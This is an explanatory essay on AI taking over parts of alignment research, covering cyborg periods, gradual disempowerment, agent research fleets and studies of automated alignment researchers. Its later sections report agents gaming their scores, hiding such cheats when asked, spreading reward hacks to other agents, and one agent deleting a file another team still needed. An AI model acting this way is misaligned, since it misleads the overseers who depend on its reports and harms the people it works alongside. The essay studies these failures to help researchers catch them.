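The AI Futures forecast doesn't give an end date for a cyborg period. Lifland and colleagues count AI as a superhuman researcher roughly when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than employ only the world's best human researchers without AI. Such AI would outperform people working without it, but a team of both might do better still, as teams did for some years in chess. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. His forecast doesn't date the end of a cyborg period either, because a system that can build its successor without people might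 still build a better one with them.

### Where five domains stand

The evidence from 2026 is much better for some domains than for others. The periods in this table are rough judgements because none of the evidence compares people, AI and human-AI teams on the same tasks.

| Domain | Evidence | Likely period |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Cotra infers that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast | Cyborg |
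| Mathematics | Clark reported in May that mathematicians and Google's Gemini had found new proofs together | Cyborg, perhaps near its end |
| Cybersecurity | Lermen cites Anthropic's Mythos model as strong at both attack and defence | Cyborg or later |
| Persuasion | In December 2025 Forethought listed personalised misinformation at scale as a change that might come early | Unclear |
| Coordination | In November Lifland and colleagues were still calling for an industry-wide pause and an international agreement | Probably human |

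The mathematics entry is already out of date because AI has since solved far more famous problems. Persuasion is the hardest to place because a list of possible changes shows what people expected, but is little evidence of how well AI persuades.

Trajectory C fits this picture best, with AI research ahead of coordination. But the evidence on AI research comes mostly from one company, and the evidence on coordination is indirect. Companies may have failed to agree on a pause because they don't want one, in which case better negotiating tools wouldn't help. Coordination could also still catch up, especially if a serious accident makes governments more willing to use the tools they have.

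### When it becomes too late to change course

Kulveit's comparison with the stock exchange suggested that people could become too dependent on AI to switch it off. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader mechanism that requires neither a sudden takeover nor an AI system that seeks power.

People influence economies and governments deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these institutions need them. Roughly 60% of US national income goes to labour, so most customers have money because someone needs their work. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order. If AI can do this work, institutions have less reason to keep people prosperous or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue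 and can ignore their citizens.

Competition could produce this outcome even if nobody wants it. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose customers to a faster rival, and a state that does the same may fall behind another state.

One institution can't easily protect people from another, either. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone by taxing AI companies. People can still buy food, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. The coordination route carries a similar risk, because a coalition strong enough to control AI may not need the people it protects.

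People could lose their leverage this way even during a cyborg period. If a company needs 50 people to get the best results from its AI, those 50 may be very powerful while the thousands it used to employ have no bargaining power.

The argument that people would lose influence permanently is weaker. Voters could still tax or restrict AI if they noticed the problem early and officials obeyed them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies profiting from AI will use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which is plausible but doesn't show that the companies will always win. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption in such scenarios, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If social disruption damaged the industries that AI depends on, progress might stall and give people time to respond, though they would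 have to do so during a crisis.

Kulveit doesn't think the outcome is fixed. Replying to a company that presented full automation of work as inevitable, he described a race between people building coordination technology and AI that empowers humans, and people trying to make human labour worthless as fast as possible. He argued that humanity is not a very coordinated agent now but could become one, and could then choose which technologies to develop. Someone in the same discussion thought the first group had almost no chance. Countries have cut their nuclear arsenals since the Cold War, which is some evidence against complete fatalism, although they could count warheads more easily than they could monitor AI research.

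Correcting course also requires people to notice that they are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also propose measuring what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Ordinary economic statistics could miss the change, because output and living standards might keep rising while people lost control over them.

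## Using AI assistance in alignment research

Researchers don't need a treaty or new economic statistics to start using AI well in their own work. Kulveit and Hadshar thought it would still take effort. In *Cyborg Periods*, they listed what even one person working with one AI system would need:

- Enough understanding of the AI's strengths and weaknesses.
- New ways of factoring cognition, which means splitting a thinking task into parts and giving each part to whoever does it best, human or AI.
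- Specialised workflows and good interfaces to put the split into practice.
- Changes to the AI system to suit the work.

Kulveit and Hadshar advised people to practise early, in the sub-domains where automation was further along, and hoped that people outside alignment research would do the same. An alignment researcher following this advice today would probably start with writing code and running experiments. Some habits won't carry over to harder steps, because a researcher can judge an AI's code by running it but can't check its choice of research question that way.

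### Steering one model or directing many

Their example of such practice was *Cyborgism*, a February 2023 essay by Nicholas Kees and janus, a pseudonymous researcher. It is about raw GPT models, which have not yet been trained to behave as assistants. A raw model continues any text it is given. It often loses the thread, and changing a few words of the text can completely change its direction. Kees and janus saw uses for these flaws, because such a model can take an absurd assumption seriously, approach a problem afresh each time, and produce dozens of continuations of which only one has to be good. The human steers by supplying the goal and the long-term thread, and the model extends the human's thinking.

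Their main example of a suitable tool was Loom, which displays text as a tree. The user asks for several continuations from any point, prunes the ones that go wrong and carries on from the best. This gives the user a lot of control, but not all of it, because the model generates the options they choose from.

Kees and janus opposed building autonomous research assistants because they feared the work would bring dangerous systems closer. An assistant needs stable goals and long-term coherence, and so does an AI system that could take power from people. AI companies have built capable agents anyway, and an alignment researcher who avoids them now probably gives up a lot of help without slowing anyone down. Loom's approach still suits brainstorming, where one good idea in fifty is enough.

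Its weakness is speed, because a person who steers every step also sets the pace. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the limit. If AI makes a fraction *p* of a project *s* times faster, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 80% of a project go ten times faster, the whole project goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times, faster. Even if the AI did its 80% instantly, the project would go only five times faster. A ten-week project would take 2.8 weeks with the tenfold speedup, and two of those weeks would be unassisted work. Halving the unassisted work would raise the overall speedup to about 5.6, which is more than an infinitely fast AI could achieve without that change. Amdahl's law, which gives these figures, assumes that the project stays the same, but a researcher with quick experiments might run ten versions instead of one and get a better answer in the same time.

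Ben Goldhaber and Jesse Hoogland wanted researchers to embrace agents. In *Building AI Research Fleets* (January 2025), they pointed out that factories did not replace craftsmen with mechanical craftsmen, but broke the craft into small repeatable tasks. They expected something similar in research, with each researcher directing many specialised agents that work independently and ask for guidance when they need it. Their advice was quite practical:

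- Researchers should spend time every week automating some of their own work, try many tools, and keep reading good writing from before 2023 so that AI text does not lower their standards.
- Organisations should write good documentation and keep code and notes together, so that an agent can find the context it needs. They should make one person responsible for automation and tolerate some early mistakes.
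- The wider community should share the results of its experiments and study how other industries automated.

They also told people to start from the workflow they already have, since too much theorising is a risk. Amdahl's law still applies to a fleet of agents, though. If one person has to approve the work of 50 agents, that person's reading speed limits how fast the project can move.

### Which period alignment research is in

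In 2023, Kulveit and Hadshar wrote that alignment research was in its human period. Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme show that at least part of the field is no longer in that period.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The problem resembles one that people will face if they have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

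PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents, because they could invent methods and submit them for scoring as often as they liked, while the humans only tuned existing ones. But the gap is large enough that the result is still interesting.

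The agents' methods did not always work in other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems and found no clear improvement.

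The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some ran the code they were supposed to judge and read off the answer. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct label. People caught these tricks and disqualified the results. People had also chosen the problem, built the scoring system and given each agent a different rough direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. They also did worse when people made them follow a fixed workflow.

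In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark called proposing research directions the only meaningful role a human had played. This understates the work of building a score worth improving, but the next study tested his claim about research directions.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents reduce ten faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers also had up to eight hours to propose methods. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

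A fairer comparison was between 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so the comparison showed no synergy. It is close to the performance test described earlier, with humans contributing very little to the team.

People still chose the faults, picked the benchmarks, read samples from each by hand and kept one test hidden from the agents. They also set a loose check meant to reject methods that made a model less capable. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the check only caught drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. An agent need not report the drops the check misses in order to improve the scores it is given.

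Alignment research as a whole seems to be in its cyborg period. Improving a score that somebody else has defined is in its AI period or close to it, but deciding what to score is much less automated.

In March 2026, David Africa argued in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that this second kind of work is the bottleneck. He expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. He expected it to make people perhaps twice as productive at formalising, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question, with no big change within 18 months. One of his examples is "deceptive alignment", in which an AI only appears to share its developers' aims. The term has to be defined precisely enough that a test for it measures the right thing. An AI can suggest 20 definitions, but somebody has to recognise which one captures the worry. He thought choosing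 research directions would be automated last.

The studies don't refute Africa's argument, because the agents in both began with a problem people had already formalised. His evidence is thin, as he admits, and comes mostly from what researchers say about their own work. He also wrote before METR reported how much AI research at Anthropic had sped up, so 18 months may be too long.

### Which results people can check

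If Africa is right about where people are needed, those people also have to be good at judging the work AI gives them. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research distinguished three kinds of work by how people evaluate it. For some work, they can watch a number go up. In ordinary empirical science, they can run another experiment or test a prediction. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, and they never get to see the answer. Carlsmith was fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research and more worried about conceptual work, such as describing a new threat or setting an overall strategy.

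People can also judge the process that produced a result. Researchers usually know that a colleague is trying to do good work, so they have less need to check every line. They have less reason to assume this about an AI. Carlsmith would therefore use automated empirical research to study how AI systems behave and which review methods catch mistakes, then use the findings to judge conceptual work.

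Empirical research may be harder to judge than this suggests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that such research is full of small judgement calls, and that training an AI to please human reviewers leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Some of these will be errors that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test.

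Adding up the evidence is also hard. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that a model is secretly pursuing its own aims, and each of ten papers halves those odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024. If all ten rest on the same assumption, so that they in effect repeat one piece of evidence, the odds fall only to 1 to 2, a 33% chance. Using AI agents makes it easier to mistake repeated evidence for independent evidence, because copies of the same model tend to share blind spots. In most sciences later experiments would expose the error, but in alignment research a company might release the model first.

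### A procedure for one project

These arguments suggest treating each part of a project separately:

1. Split the project into choosing the question, formalising it, running experiments, and checking and interpreting the results.
2. Try the AI on each step of a finished project that was not in its training data. Compare its work alone with the work of a person using it, and note whether anyone can tell a good result from a bad one.
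3. Give the AI the steps where its work holds up and people can check it. Keep the others, and use the AI there as a critic.
4. Record the hours each step takes and every error, including the step where it began. Plant a few known errors to find out how many the reviewer catches, and count wrong overrides as well.
5. Repeat the trial when a new model comes out.

Bowkis and colleagues propose using finished projects and planted errors to study automated research in general, but a single team can also use both on a small scale.

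Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training a small model on examples of honest uncertainty makes it less likely to give up a correct answer when a user objects. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Researcher's hours alone | Researcher's hours with AI | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 6 | 5 | Researcher, with AI raising objections |
| Formalising it | 10 | 8 | Researcher, with AI suggesting measures |
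| Running experiments | 60 | 6 | AI, after the researcher approves the plan |
| Checking and interpreting | 14 | 19 | Researcher, with AI searching for errors |
| Total | 90 | 38 | |

The experiments take a tenth of the researcher's time, but the whole project goes only about 2.4 times faster. Checking takes longer than before because the researcher did not watch the experiments and because something went wrong.

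The agent reports a great success. The model gave up its correct answer in 40 of 100 conversations before training and in only 10 afterwards. The researcher then reads the transcripts and finds that in 27 conversations the trained model says it isn't sure and gives no answer, so it has nothing to give up. It states the correct answer and sticks to it in 63 conversations, compared with 60 before training, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

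The agent ran the experiment properly, but the measure was flawed, so the researcher records the mistake under formalising and adds a count of answers that the model gives and sticks to. A researcher working alone might have chosen the same measure, but would probably have noticed the evasive answers sooner. When the next model comes out, the researcher can ask it what is wrong with the original measure. If it finds this flaw and most of the others in the team's records, it can take on more of the formalising.

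### What goes wrong

The most common failure is work that looks plausible but is poor. Goldhaber and Hoogland call it "AI slop" and warn about it twice. A fluent report can hide an experiment that answers the wrong question, as in the example. Warning signs include a surprisingly large effect, a write-up with no failed attempts, and a result that disappears on new data. It helps to read raw transcripts and to use a test the agent has never seen.

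Agents that cheat are harder to deal with. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

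The choice of model clearly matters, but even if the 0.8% rate held in research and each run were independent, 100 runs would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one cheat. If cheating raises the score, a team that keeps only the highest-scoring run is also likely to select a cheat. Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable safeguard. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

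Cheating also spreads within fleets of agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% did even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem, at 70% compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record.

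This is awkward because sharing results seems to help. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' shared forum in a single trial, performance fell by about six points. A team could keep the forum but delete cheats from it instead of marking them as rejected, and replace any agent that has seen a cheat. Vaid's results support both precautions, though they don't show how well either would work in a real research project.

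People can also fail by approving work they have not really checked. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which this happened even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software students who stopped evaluating what AI gave them and then relied on it more when they got stuck. One student delegated most fully the parts of a project they knew least about, and could not tell whether the AI was on the right track. This study's evidence comes from interviews and survey answers, so it shows how the problem can develop but not how common it is.

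In a research team, the signs would be review times that fall as the workload grows, planted errors that nobody catches, and reviewers who can't explain why a result should be true. Reminding reviewers to think may not help much. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that made people examine an AI's plan before using it. People who had to consider the plan's assumptions judged errors most accurately, but not significantly better than people who saw no prompt.

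Over a longer period, people may lose the skills they need for checking. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises several experiments, with mixed results. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new code library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. In trials with 1,222 people, AI help improved immediate performance but harmed later unaided work, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. Contractor and Reyes, however, found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

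How people use AI therefore seems to matter more than whether they use it. However, the participants chose how to use it, and the more capable or motivated ones may have chosen better. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked AI for help with logic puzzles did worse after losing access to it, and suggests designing interfaces that encourage people to try first without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and linked signs of AI use to slower improvement, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests. Most of the experiments were short, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that results like Shen and Tamkin's do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss.

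Even so, a researcher can easily guard against it by attempting a step before asking AI for help, and occasionally doing a whole experiment by hand. This matters most for people new to the field. Africa recommends funding people with good research judgement and no longer paying for routine implementation, but many researchers presumably developed their judgement by doing that routine work. If AI does all of it, the field will need another way to train the people who check the AI.
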